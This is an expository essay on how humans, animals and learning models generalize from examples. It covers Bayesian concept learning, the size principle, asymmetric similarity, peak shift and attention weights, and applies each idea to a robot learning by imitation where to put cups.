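In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum argued that a single Bayesian calculation produces both generalization by comparing new cases with remembered examples and generalization by applying rules. Many psychologists have supposed that these are two separate ways of generalizing. In his experiment, eight people saw one or more numbers up to 100 that a computer program accepted, then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

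After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 a little higher than 9, presumably because 8 is mathematically related to 16, and 17 higher than 87, presumably because 17 is closer to 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave lower ratings to numbers further outside the range of the examples, and the ratings fell below 0.5 about two or three units beyond the outermost examples.

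The size principle explains the difference between the two sets of four. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four examples favour it by about 4,800 to 1. Averaging over the hypotheses then gives almost the same answers as using "powers of two" alone. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval that fits contains 8 numbers, and the one from 15 to 24 contains 10. Four examples favour the smaller interval by only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals therefore remain plausible, and averaging over them produces a gradient.

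Tenenbaum's full model used 5,083 hypotheses and accounted for 91% of the variance in people's ratings. A version that ignored the sizes of the sets accounted for 74% and did well only after a single example. A version that always picked the smallest set, without averaging, accounted for 47% and did well only when a simple rule fitted. These results are good evidence that set size and averaging both matter, though they come from only eight people.

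How quickly people settle on a rule depends on the competing hypotheses. In a word-learning experiment, people generalized in a graded way after seeing one toy animal called a "blicket", but restricted the word to Dalmatians after seeing only three Dalmatians called "blickets". When the hypotheses were heavily overlapping rectangles in a space of continuous features, people needed about 50 examples to settle on the smallest rectangle.

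*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that people playing the number game moved flexibly between rules and similarity, while language models relied more on mathematical rules. People generalized from one example, but the models needed more. A Bayesian model matched the people better than the language models did.

### When more examples widen the response

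Other theories predict that extra examples widen generalization. In the psychologist Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, a learner stores every example and uses Shepard's exponential curve to measure a new item's similarity to each one. It adds up the similarities within each category, then chooses each category with a probability proportional to its total. Suppose an ambiguous cup has a similarity of 0.1 to every demonstrated cup on both shelves. With four demonstrations for each shelf, the totals are equal and the learner chooses the left shelf half the time. With twelve for the left shelf and four for the right, the totals are 1.2 and 0.4, and it chooses left 75% of the time.

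Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, found both narrowing and widening with the same stimuli, rectangles containing a vertical line that varied in position for some participants and in height for others. Each participant saw four or twelve examples of a category, covering the same range. When this was the only category, the eight extra examples made people about 13 percentage points less likely to include items outside the range. When people also saw four examples of a second category and had to choose between the two, the extra examples made them about 7 points more likely to put items from the gap between them into the first category. People who instead rated probabilities in the two-category task showed no clear change.

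A third experiment, with 298 people and two categories, varied the explanation for why one category had eight extra examples. People who were told that all 16 objects had been picked at random from a catalogue extended the larger category further than people who saw four examples of each. People who were told that a helpful teacher had picked the eight extra examples did not. This shows that people consider how the examples were selected. The result only partly supports the Bayesian account, because strong sampling should have narrowed the larger category for the teacher group, and it stayed the same.

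Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that people assume strong sampling when they see one category and weak sampling when they see two, where they may take the larger number of examples as a sign that the category is more common. The researchers acknowledge that neither theory explains why people would switch. Most imitators choose between several actions, so the two-category result may be the closer parallel. If an engineer adds demonstrations of one action just because they are easy to record, an imitator that sums similarities could use that action in more of the doubtful cases.

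### Features and one-way similarity

The hypotheses in these calculations are sets that need not correspond to regions of a space, so similarity need not be based on distance. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argued that people often compare lists of features instead of measuring distances. Distances are the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but similarity seems to break both rules. As an example of the second, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not at all alike.

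In Tversky's contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

Here A∩B is the set of features that a and b share, A−B is the set only a has, and B−A is the set only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky proposed that when people are asked "how similar is a to b?", they concentrate on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose a small country has five equally prominent features, a large one has twelve, and they share four. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the small country to the large one is 4 − 0.5 − 1.6 = 1.9. The similarity of the large country to the small one is 4 − 4 − 0.2 = −0.2.

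Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of the same 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between groups. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. Tversky found asymmetries in perception too. In an experiment with briefly flashed letters, people compared a changing letter with a fixed standard. They mistook the two for the same letter 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the changing letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time in the reverse case.

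The asymmetry in ratings has been hard to replicate. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, failed to find it in two experiments. In one of these, with 30 pairs of words, the average ratings in the two directions were 5.08 and 5.06 on a nine-point scale. They found a small difference, 4.22 against 3.97, only when the same people rated each pair in both directions, one right after the other. Tversky's results with letters do not depend on ratings, so they are better evidence against treating similarity as a distance. Shepard's formula for g could not reveal an asymmetry, because it multiplies the confusions in the two directions together.

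The Bayesian account produces one-way generalization without extra assumptions. If each hypothesis counts as a feature, the probability of generalizing from a known thing to a new one is

(weight of shared features) / (weight of shared features + weight of features that only the known thing has).

Features that only the new thing has do not affect generalization. In the example of the two countries, with equal weights, generalization from the small country to the large one is 4/5, or 80%, and from the large one to the small one it is 4/12, or 33%. An imitator needs this asymmetry. Somebody who wraps a tin mug will almost certainly want a champagne flute wrapped as well, but wrapping a flute is only weak evidence that they would want the mug wrapped.

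The psychologist Dedre Gentner objected in *Exhuming similarity* (2002) that Tenenbaum and Griffiths' formula predicts the wrong asymmetry for similarity. People find Nepal more similar to China than China is to Nepal. Tenenbaum and Griffiths match their formula to the similarity of the new thing to the known one. When people compare Nepal to China, China is the known case and its many distinctive features count in full, so Nepal should seem *less* similar to China than China does to Nepal. Tenenbaum and Griffiths had allowed that a judgement of similarity might draw on generalization in either direction or on a mixture of both. This avoids the contradiction, but the account then no longer predicts which direction people will find more similar.

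### Testing the size principle

If generalization underlies similarity, features that few things have should count for more when people judge similarity. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested this by working out how much weight each feature needed to reproduce people's similarity ratings. The size principle predicts that a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the number of things that have it, if the prior probabilities are similar.

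Across 15 sets of words for things such as birds and tools, the correlation between the logarithms of a feature's weight and size averaged −0.43. Across 17 smaller collections from earlier research, it averaged −0.63, but this figure is less reliable than it looks because many of those collections had fewer than ten features with nonzero weight. Across five sets of 120 photographs, with features taken from a neural network trained to recognize images, it averaged about −0.42.

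Rarer features therefore tend to count for more, but the strength of the relation varied a lot between data sets, even between two lists of fruit, and Peterson and Griffiths found no explanation for this. The relation also doesn't show that people assume strong sampling, because Navarro and Perfors had already derived it in 2010 from the idea that people choose features whose members closely resemble each other, without assuming anything about how someone picked the examples.

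Gentner also doubts that rarity explains which features matter. Tenenbaum and Griffiths had used the size principle to explain why people often care more about relations than about individual parts. With three positions and ten possible shapes for each, only 10 patterns have the same shape throughout, while 100 have a triangle on top. Gentner asked 19 people whether a blacksmith repairing a horseshoe was more like a blacksmith having lunch or an electrician repairing a heater. Fifteen chose the electrician, although repairing is common and blacksmiths are rare. The test was small and used only one item, but it shows that a common relation can outweigh a rare kind of object.

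### Where the sets come from

The size principle, which favours hypotheses that cover fewer numbers, cannot explain generalization by itself. Suppose the examples in the number game are 60, 80, 10 and 30. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" covers eight numbers and "multiples of ten" covers ten, so the size principle favours the first rule by 2.4 to 1. People never consider that rule, so the Bayesian account has to give it a very low prior. Lee (2001), in *Extending Bayesian concept learning to deal with representational complexity and adaptation*, therefore called for measures of complexity to limit the freedom to choose hypotheses.

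In *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (2022), the philosopher Nina Poth argues that similarity is still needed to specify the hypotheses and their sizes. Nobody knows how many mushrooms there have been or will be, so a learner cannot find the size of "mushroom" by counting. It could instead estimate the size from how much mushrooms differ from one another, which requires a measure of similarity. Poth concludes that the Bayesian account unifies the patterns of generalization that Shepard and Tversky described, but not their theories of similarity, which it complements instead of replacing.

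Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) replied to critics in *Some specifics about generalization* by identifying what their approach adds to models of mental representation and process. The number game supports them, since the shift from gradients to rules follows from the calculation once the hypotheses are in place. But Poth's objection also applies to their evidence, because Tenenbaum built the hypotheses for the word-learning experiment by clustering people's similarity judgements, and modelled the number hypotheses on a similar analysis of the digits 0 to 9.

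Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggest that learners may form some of their hypotheses by noticing which things cluster together, before anyone attaches a consequence to them. How a learner generalizes then depends on which clusters it has formed. If the three cups in the demonstrations are all white, and the robot's hypotheses include "white objects" but not "cups", each further white cup will make it more confident that it should wrap the white saucepan and leave the blue cup unwrapped.

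## How negative examples move the strongest response

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons saw only one colour in training and got food for pecking at it. Most learners also encounter cases in which the response is wrong. A robot that watches one cup go on the right shelf, for example, will probably watch others go on the left. Such negative examples weaken the response to anything similar to them, and they can also move the peak of the generalization gradient, so that the learner responds most strongly to something it never encountered in training.

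### Pigeons with two colours

The psychologist H. M. Hanson demonstrated this with pigeons in experiments published in 1957 and 1959. Every bird got food for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres (S+). One group saw no other colour in training. The other groups also saw an unrewarded colour (S−), whose wavelength was closer to S+ for some groups than for others.

The birds that saw only S+ gave the usual symmetrical gradient, with its peak at 550 nanometres. Livesey and McLaren (2009) report in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that when S− was 560 nanometres, the birds strongly preferred 540 to 550, a peak shift of about 10 nanometres. The gradient still had a peak, because pecking fell off sharply at 530 nanometres and below. The closer S− was to S+, the further the peak moved. Thomas replicated that pattern in animals in 1962, according to Lee, Cahyadi and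 colleagues (2024) in *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*. Researchers have since found peak shift in bees, goldfish, horses and people.

### Subtracting one gradient from another

In 1937, twenty years before Hanson reported this result, the American psychologist Kenneth Spence described a mechanism that would produce it. In Spence's theory, food at S+ builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which spreads to similar stimuli. The lack of food at S− builds a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, which spreads in the same way. The strength of the response is the excitation minus the inhibition.

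Suppose that both gradients are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 nanometres, and that inhibition is half as strong as excitation. At wavelength x the response is then

R(x) = exp(−(x − 550)²/800) − 0.5 · exp(−(x − 560)²/800).

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 540 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 544 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 550 (S+) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
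| 560 (S−) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The response peaks near 544 nanometres. The excitation curve is almost flat near its top at 550, so moving from 550 to 544 lowers excitation by only 0.04. The inhibition curve is much steeper there, so the same move lowers inhibition by 0.08. Below 544, excitation starts to fall faster than inhibition, and the response declines.

This calculation gets the direction of the shift right but not much else. It gives only a slight preference for 544 over 550 nanometres, while Hanson's birds had a strong one. Subtraction can only weaken a response, yet pigeons often peck faster after training with an S−. This effect is called behavioural contrast, and Grossberg (2020) treats it together with peak shift in *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*. If inhibition stays at half strength, an S− at 555 nanometres moves the calculated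 peak by only about 4 nanometres, less than an S− at 560 does, but Hanson found a larger shift with the S− at 555.

Half strength was an arbitrary choice, though. If the learner instead keeps adjusting both strengths until it responds at exactly 1 to S+ and 0 to S−, it needs a lot of excitation (about 4.5) and nearly as much inhibition (about 4.0), because the two colours are so similar. The peak then moves to 537 nanometres, where the response is 1.6 times as strong as at S+. With S− at 570 the peak is at 543, and with S− at 555 it is at about 534, so a closer S− now produces a larger shift. Livesey and McLaren note that models that learn from prediction errors in roughly this way can fit animals' gradients very accurately. An imitator trained to near-zero loss also learns by correcting errors.

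Adding up two gradients does not explain every result. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* (2016) fitted Gaussian gradients of excitation and inhibition for ants that had learned to tell one odour from another, and the sum of the gradients left large errors.

### Why the shape of the gradient matters

Exponential gradients, the kind that Shepard's law predicts, give a different answer. Let u be the distance from S+ on the side away from S−, and let both gradients have the same width k. The response is

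R(u) = exp(−u/k) − 0.5 · exp(−(u + 10)/k) = exp(−u/k) · [1 − 0.5 · exp(−10/k)].

The term in square brackets does not depend on u. With k at 20 nanometres it equals 0.70, so S− reduces the response by 30% at 550 nanometres and at every shorter wavelength. This lowers the curve but leaves its peak at S+. From S+ towards S−, excitation falls while inhibition rises, so the peak cannot be there.

Peak shift is therefore evidence against combining Spence's subtraction with two pure exponentials of equal width. It fits the Gaussian curves that some researchers prefer. It could also fit Shepard's view that perceptual errors round off the top of an exponential, but then the peak could move only about as far as the rounded part extends, because beyond it both curves still shrink by a constant factor per unit of distance.

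### Exaggerated eggs

Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, had found a similar effect in untrained animals. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that an animal responds to more strongly than to the natural one. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus let ringed plovers choose between normal eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown, and painted dummies. The birds preferred dummies with black spots on white, which have more contrast than real eggs.

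After reviewing a century of experiments, Ghirlanda and Enquist concluded that supernormal stimulation and peak shift do not differ in principle. They attribute both to interference between positive and negative stimuli, and they found much the same patterns in learned and inherited responses. The plover's negative stimuli were presumably objects like pebbles, which its ancestors did better to avoid sitting on. This explanation is harder to check than Hanson's result, because Hanson chose the S− and nobody knows exactly what the plover's was.

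A preference for exaggerated versions can be useful because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it makes an animal less likely to mistake a predator or a possible mate for something else. If pebbles are duller than eggs, an unusually vivid object is less likely to be a pebble. People likewise recognize caricatures of faces more easily than the faces themselves.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model for intensity, in which stimuli are more alike the more strongly they activate the same receptors, makes a stronger prediction here. It ranks each stimulus by its overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−. Suppose S+ is a pair of lamps with brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6, and S− is the same pair with the brightnesses swapped. The difference is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 for S+ itself, 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 for lamps at 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.2 for lamps at 0 and 1. The total brightness stays the same, but the difference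 keeps rising along the line from S− through S+ until the lamps reach their limits.

Wavelength works differently because each colour receptor reacts most to one wavelength and less to those on either side of it. As the light moves further from S+, the receptors that S+ activated stop reacting and the response declines. The same rule can therefore produce a peak on one dimension and a steady rise on another, depending on how the senses encode the stimulus.

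### Learning a relation instead

Hanson's birds might instead have learned that the shorter of the two wavelengths brings food. Psychologists had long debated a similar idea because of an effect called transposition. An animal trained to choose the darker of two greys, then offered that grey and an even darker one, will often choose the new one. It seems to have learned to choose whichever grey is darker.

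Spence's theory explains transposition without assuming that the animal learns a relation between the stimuli. In the calculation above, the response is 0.58 at 540 nanometres and 0.56 at 550, so a bird offered both should choose 540. It should also choose 540 over 530, where the response is 0.44, whereas a bird that had learned to choose the shorter wavelength would choose 530. The sharp drop in pecking at 530 therefore supports Spence's theory, at least for pigeons.

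People often behave as the relational account predicts. In most experiments with simple stimuli, such as tones, weights or greys, their accuracy keeps rising towards the ends of the scale, where the stimuli least resemble those in training. Livesey and McLaren suspected that this happens because people notice a rule, so they made the rule hard to notice. Their 32 participants learned to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, with trials on unrelated patterns in between. By the end of training they were right only about two-thirds of the time. They were then tested without feedback on 15 colours from greenish yellow to greenish blue. In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the training colours and fell towards the ends, but by the last third it no longer fell.

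In a second experiment, the researchers asked people after the test what had distinguished the training colours. Of the 74 who had learned the task well enough to count, 42 described the difference correctly, and their accuracy rose towards the ends of the scale from the start of the test. The other 32 showed a peak shift early in the test and lost it later, presumably because the wider range of colours made the difference obvious. Some of the 42 may also have noticed the difference only during the test, since the question came last.

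Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, tried to disrupt a rule that people already had. They showed people patterns of nine circles from two categories that differed slightly in colour and size, and told each person which of these two features to attend to. The hint applied on every test trial for one group but on only half the trials for the other. On trials where it applied, the first group's accuracy rose as the patterns became more extreme, while the second group's rose and then fell. Among the 184 people analysed, the two groups' accuracy curves clearly differed in shape, but the second group's fall narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

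The same people also rated how typical each pattern was of its category, and in both groups the ratings dropped towards the extremes. People with a usable rule were therefore most accurate on the patterns they found least typical, so a map of perceived similarity would not have predicted their choices.

### When an average hides two kinds of learner

Later work suggests that peak shift in people may not be a single phenomenon. Lee and colleagues asked people to predict whether colours on a scale from green to blue would lead to a fictitious electric shock. S+ was in the middle, and S− was two, four or six steps away. They sorted the participants by the shape of their response curves. Of those who were not just guessing, half gave a curve that rose and stayed high, as expected if they were following a rule, and half gave a curve that fell again beyond S+.

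Averaging the ratings of people who rely on similarity with those of people who use a rule can create a shift that hardly anyone shows. Suppose one person relies on similarity and rates how strongly they expect the shock as 90, 80, 50 and 20 at S+ and at three points increasingly far beyond it. Another person uses a rule and gives 70, 90, 95 and 100. The averages are 80, 85, 72.5 and 60, which peak one point beyond S+, although the first person's ratings peak at S+ and the second person's peak at the farthest point.

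Contrary to Hanson's result, the study found a larger average peak shift when S− was further from S+. People in the hardest condition were also more likely to use a rule. Earlier experiments on people had found both patterns. These results don't refute Spence's account of pigeons, but an average curve alone cannot show which process produced it. Averages can mislead in the same way with networks. If an engineer trains one policy ten times from different random starting points, the average of the ten could peak where no single policy does.

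### Other actions as negative examples

An imitator that chooses among a fixed set of actions usually scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Because these sum to one, raising the probability of one action in a situation lowers the probability of the others. Every demonstration of "left" is therefore an unlabelled negative example for "right". Lee and Livesey make the same point about experiments with two keys, where each stimulus serves as the S− for the other. The two peaks should then move apart, and the psychologist Donald Blough found such a two-way shift in pigeons in 1973.

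How far the effect extends depends on the kind of classifier. Suppose a person puts a 10-centimetre cup on the right shelf and an 8-centimetre cup on the left. A linear classifier multiplies the size by a weight and adds a constant, so its score for "right" grows without limit as cups get larger. A local kernel classifier adds a Gaussian bump around the 10-centimetre cup and subtracts an equal one around the 8-centimetre cup, much as in Spence's theory. The table gives each classifier's probability of choosing the right shelf. The bumps have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the scores are scaled so that both classifiers give the same probabilities for the two demonstrated cups.

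| Cup size | Linear classifier | Local kernel classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm (shown, left) | 12% | 12% |
| 10 cm (shown, right) | 88% | 88% |
| 11 cm | 98% | 94% |
| 12 cm | 99.8% | 92% |
| 14 cm | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 16 cm | over 99.9% | 51% |

Both classifiers are more confident about an 11-centimetre cup than about the one they were trained on. Their predictions differ for larger cups, and the demonstrations don't settle which is right. If large cups go on the right because they don't fit under the left shelf, the linear classifier's high confidence about a 16-centimetre cup is justified. If a 16-centimetre "cup" is really a vase that belongs on neither shelf, the kernel classifier's 51% is more appropriate, though a robot that has to choose a shelf will still put the vase on one of them. Whether a trained network behaves more like the linear classifier or the kernel classifier depends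 largely on the network's own kernel.

The response also depends on how similarity is converted into choice. Nosofsky's model chooses each category in proportion to its total similarity, which gives a different result from the same two bumps. A 16-centimetre cup has very little similarity to either demonstration, about 0.011 for the cup on the right and 0.0003 for the one on the left, but the first number is so much larger that the model chooses "right" 97% of the time. This percentage keeps rising for larger cups, whereas with exponential gradients it would level off at 10 centimetres. A response that rises to the end of the scale therefore does not prove that a learner has found a rule.

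### What counts as a negative example

In Hanson's experiment, S− meant no food. For an imitator, what counts as negative depends on the recorded data and how the loss uses them. If the recording includes "do nothing" as an action, every idle moment is a negative example for all the other actions. If the engineer deletes the idle moments to save space, those negative examples disappear. An action that nobody demonstrates, such as dropping the cup, has negative examples in every recorded situation and no positive ones. Unrecorded situations provide neither positive nor negative examples.

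If a robot is choosing among three shelves, the correction "not that shelf" rules out one action without showing the right one. The usual behaviour-cloning loss can't use this correction, because it works by raising the probability of a demonstrated action. The engineer has to add a separate penalty or ask the person for the right shelf.

The position of the negative examples matters as much as their number. *When time matters* (2026) reports training a response with an S− on each side of S+, which should make the two inhibitory gradients cancel and leave the peak where it was. It also cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues that found no peak shift in people trained this way. According to *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* (Caldicott, Pike and colleagues, 2024), the gradient becomes narrower as the two negative stimuli get closer to S+. So if a robot sees both small and very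 large cups go on the left and medium ones on the right, its strongest "right" response should stay at medium. A linear classifier that uses only size could not learn this, because its score can only rise or only fall as size increases.

Using negatives on just one side of S+ may weaken responding to stimuli between S+ and S−. Caldicott and colleagues warn that this may happen when the peak moves away from S−. For a dog that searches for explosives, these stimuli could be real targets that smell a little like the harmless substance used in training.

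Dog trainers also have trouble predicting which way the peak will move. Colours lie on a scale of wavelengths, but odours have no agreed scale. Chemists can order molecules by the length of their carbon chains, though dogs' generalization follows that order in only some studies. The shift is similarly hard to predict for an imitator, whose embedding may have hundreds of unnamed dimensions. The peak moves away from S− in that space, so if the cups on the right are larger and bluer than those on the left, the strongest response may be to a cup that is larger and bluer still, even if the demonstrator cared only about size.

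### Peak shift in neural networks

Researchers have tested peak shift directly in small neural networks, mostly as models of animals and people. In *Modelling Dual-Processes in a Connectionist Network*, Johnson and McLaren (2022) set out to reproduce Livesey and McLaren's results without giving the network any rules. Their network had ten input units, ten hidden units and two outputs, one for each key. Each colour activated several neighbouring input units in a Gaussian pattern, so similar colours activated overlapping sets. They trained the network on two similar colours, then tested it on colours further out.

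With the input at the strength used in training, accuracy peaked just beyond the training colours and then fell. In a second test, with the input 60 times stronger and no further training, accuracy stayed high out to the ends of the colour range and rose slightly. This happened because each unit's activation levels off as its input grows. A unit that gets a tenth as much input as the most active unit has about 12% of that unit's activation at the training strength, but about 59% at the higher strength. At the higher strength, an extreme colour therefore still activates many of the units that learned about the training colours.

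Johnson and McLaren interpret the stronger input as closer attention to colour. They chose the two settings to illustrate this idea and did not fit them to people's data, so the simulation shows what such a network can do, but not what people's brains do. The same learned weights can produce either a peak or a rise, depending on the strength of the input, so the weights alone do not determine how a network will extrapolate.

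Whether a shift appears may also depend on how far training has progressed. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting shifts in generalization gradients with perceptrons*, simulated learners gradually coming to tell sounds apart. Standard networks with one or more layers did not predict shifts that appear and then fade during training. They did so only when their output units were changed to respond more like cells in the brain's cortex, which react most strongly to a preferred sound. *Individual differences during acquisition predict shifts in generalization* offers some evidence of this pattern in people. In its experiment with simulated birdsong, people of moderate skill were more likely to show a shift than those who had learned poorly or well. Testing a network only at the end of training might therefore miss an earlier shift.

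Errorless learning, a procedure designed to keep an animal from responding to S− while it learns, also changes peak shift. Ghirlanda and Enquist showed in *How training and testing histories affect generalization* that a simple network can reproduce this change, as well as the effect of testing without reward, which gradually weakens the trained response.

Evidence from larger networks is indirect. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) measured how the responses of convolutional networks, a common design for recognizing images, weaken with distance in the networks' feature space, but it did not test what happens when an experimenter adds an S−. The curves were nearly straight lines, unlike the exponential or Gaussian curves of animals. If both gradients in Spence's subtraction were straight lines, a weaker inhibitory gradient would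 leave the peak at S+, as with exponentials.

No published test of peak shift in a current robot policy or language model appears to exist, but one would not be hard to run. An engineer could train three copies of a policy to put 10-centimetre cups on the right, and also train the second to put 8-centimetre cups on the left and the third to put 9-centimetre cups on the left. Testing all three on cups from 6 to 20 centimetres would show whether the negative examples move the strongest response, whether closer ones move it further, and whether confidence eventually falls as the cups get larger.

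## How learners come to weigh some dimensions over others

In Hanson's experiments, an unrewarded colour moved the peak of the pigeons' response. Negative examples can also determine whether a dimension affects the response at all. H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison showed this in 1960 with pigeons that pecked a lit disc for food. One group heard a 1,000-hertz tone whenever pecking could bring food. The other group heard the tone in some periods and silence in others, and pecking brought food only during the tone. Both groups then heard tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz. The first group pecked about equally at every pitch, while the second pecked most near 1,000 hertz and much less at higher and lower pitches.

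*Attention & Categorization*, a chapter of a university psychology text, describes a version in which the unrewarded stimulus was a 950-hertz tone instead of silence. The two groups differed in the same way.

### Whether a dimension needs comparison

The psychologists Lashley and Wade argued in 1946 that a dimension such as pitch does not exist for an animal until the animal has compared stimuli that differ on it. Until then, the animal should respond equally to every value. Jenkins and Harrison's first group fits this claim. The group trained with silence fits it less well, because those birds' pecking depended on pitch even though they had never compared two pitches in the experiment.

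Guttman and Kalish's pigeons saw only one colour in training, yet their gradients were steep, which is a bigger problem for Lashley and Wade. A defender could reply that pigeons have compared colours all their lives, so several researchers raised birds that had not. Riley and Leuin kept newly hatched birds in light of a single wavelength (589 nanometres) and trained them to peck at a disc of that colour. The birds later pecked more at 569 nanometres than at 550, although they had never seen either. Peterson raised ducklings in the same light and tested them on a much wider range of colours. Their gradients were much flatter than those of ducklings raised normally, though not clearly flat near 589. When Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound, the gradients for pitch were flat.

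Colour therefore seems to matter somewhat to birds from the start and pitch hardly at all, and experience sharpens both. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* (2024) used an even stricter method, in which chicks hatched in darkness and spent a day with one coloured circle before choosing between that colour and others. As the title indicates, unlearned biases affected how the chicks generalized.

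Learning to tell stimuli apart may not require comparing them in quick succession. In *The Influence of Trial Sequence in Discrimination Learning*, Davis (1964) gave pigeons long runs of one stimulus at a time, and they learned at least as well as with a random order. If such comparison were necessary, mixing S+ and S− trials should have helped, because each would come soon after the other.

Training with only rewarded examples can make a gradient steeper. Hearst and Koresko rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc with a vertical line on it and never showed them another angle in training. After two sessions, the birds pecked about 50% more at a vertical line than at a horizontal one, and after fourteen, more than three times as much. One possible reason is that the line was on the disc itself. A peck that missed the disc earned nothing, so the birds had some unplanned negative examples without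 a line. A tone gives no such contrast because it fills the whole box.

### Attention as a number

Nosofsky's model, which chooses between categories by a new item's total similarity to the examples in each, gives each dimension an attention weight. In its simplest form, the distance between items x and y is

d = c · Σ wₖ|xₖ − yₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight on dimension k and the weights sum to one. The number c, called sensitivity, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Similarity is exp(−d), as in Shepard's law.

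A weight near zero produces a flat gradient like that of Jenkins and Harrison's first group. Suppose c is 3 and a new tone differs from the trained one by one unit of pitch. Their similarity is exp(−0.15), or 86%, if pitch has a weight of 0.05, but exp(−2.4), or 9%, if the weight is 0.8.

The same formula can determine where the robot puts the small blue cup after demonstrations in which a large blue cup went on the right and a small red cup on the left. Suppose red and blue differ by one unit, as do small and large, and c is again 3. The small blue cup differs from the large blue one only in size and from the small red one only in colour.

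| Weight on colour | Weight on size | Similarity to large blue cup | Similarity to small red cup | Probability of right shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Both demonstrations are the same in every row, so only the weights change the answer. The sensitivity, c, changes how strongly the agent favors one shelf. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of the right shelf is 0.65 if c is 1 and above 0.99 if c is 10.

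In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky (1989) tested whether the weights people give to dimensions change with the task. The stimuli were 16 semicircles, combining four sizes with four angles of a line drawn inside. One group of students learned to name the size and angle of each semicircle, and Nosofsky used their mistakes to map the psychological space. Four other groups learned to sort some of the semicircles into two categories, then sorted others they had not seen in training. Nosofsky fitted the model to each of these four groups by keeping the map fixed and adjusting only the sensitivity, the weight on one dimension (which determines the weight on the other) and a bias towards one category.

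One group had to sort by angle. They had never seen a large semicircle with a 54-degree line, but they had trained on an equally large one with a 58-degree line, which belonged to category 2. If people weighed both dimensions equally, they should put the new semicircle in category 2 as well. If they attended mainly to angle, it should seem more similar to the category 1 examples, which had low angles. Nosofsky found that the model predicted all four groups' choices accurately only when it included these changes in attention.

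This is a demanding test because the map came from different people doing a different task. But the results describe people who learned well, since only 41 of the 83 students in the angle group met the standard for inclusion. The best map used Euclidean distance and a Gaussian curve, which explained 96% of the variance in the naming mistakes, compared with 91% for city-block distance and an exponential. The Gaussian's rounded peak is consistent with Shepard's account, which predicts one when items are hard to tell apart, as the semicircles were.

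### Learning the weights from mistakes

Nosofsky's model does not specify how a learner arrives at its weights. Kruschke's *ALCOVE* turns the model into a small neural network that learns the weights. The network has one input for each dimension, with an adjustable attention strength, and one hidden unit for each training example. A hidden unit is more active when the current item is more similar to its example. Each hidden unit has an adjustable association with each category.

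After every trial, the network compares its output with the right answer and changes the associations and attention strengths in whatever direction reduces the squared error. Simplify it to a single output o, positive for "right" and negative for "left", with a target t of +1 or −1. Let aⱼ be the activation of example j, vⱼ its association with the output, and |hⱼₖ − xₖ| its difference from the current item on dimension k. The output is Σ vⱼaⱼ, and differentiating the error gives the change in the attention strength for dimension k:

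Δαₖ = −λ · c · (t − o) · Σ vⱼ aⱼ |hⱼₖ − xₖ|,

where λ is the learning rate.

This rule does not break the tie for the two original demonstrations. The small red and large blue cups differ by one unit in colour and one unit in size, so both attention strengths always change by the same amount. A network that starts with equal attention to both dimensions ends that way, and one that starts by attending more to size still does so at the end.

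A third demonstration, of a large red cup on the left shelf, breaks the tie between colour and size. Suppose both attention strengths start at 0.5, c is 3, and the associations have reached +0.5 for the blue cup and −0.5 for each red one. When the large red cup appears, its similarity to the large blue cup wrongly shifts the output towards "right". These two cups differ only in colour, so more attention to colour reduces the shift. Similarity to the small red cup correctly shifts the output towards "left", and less attention to size strengthens this effect.

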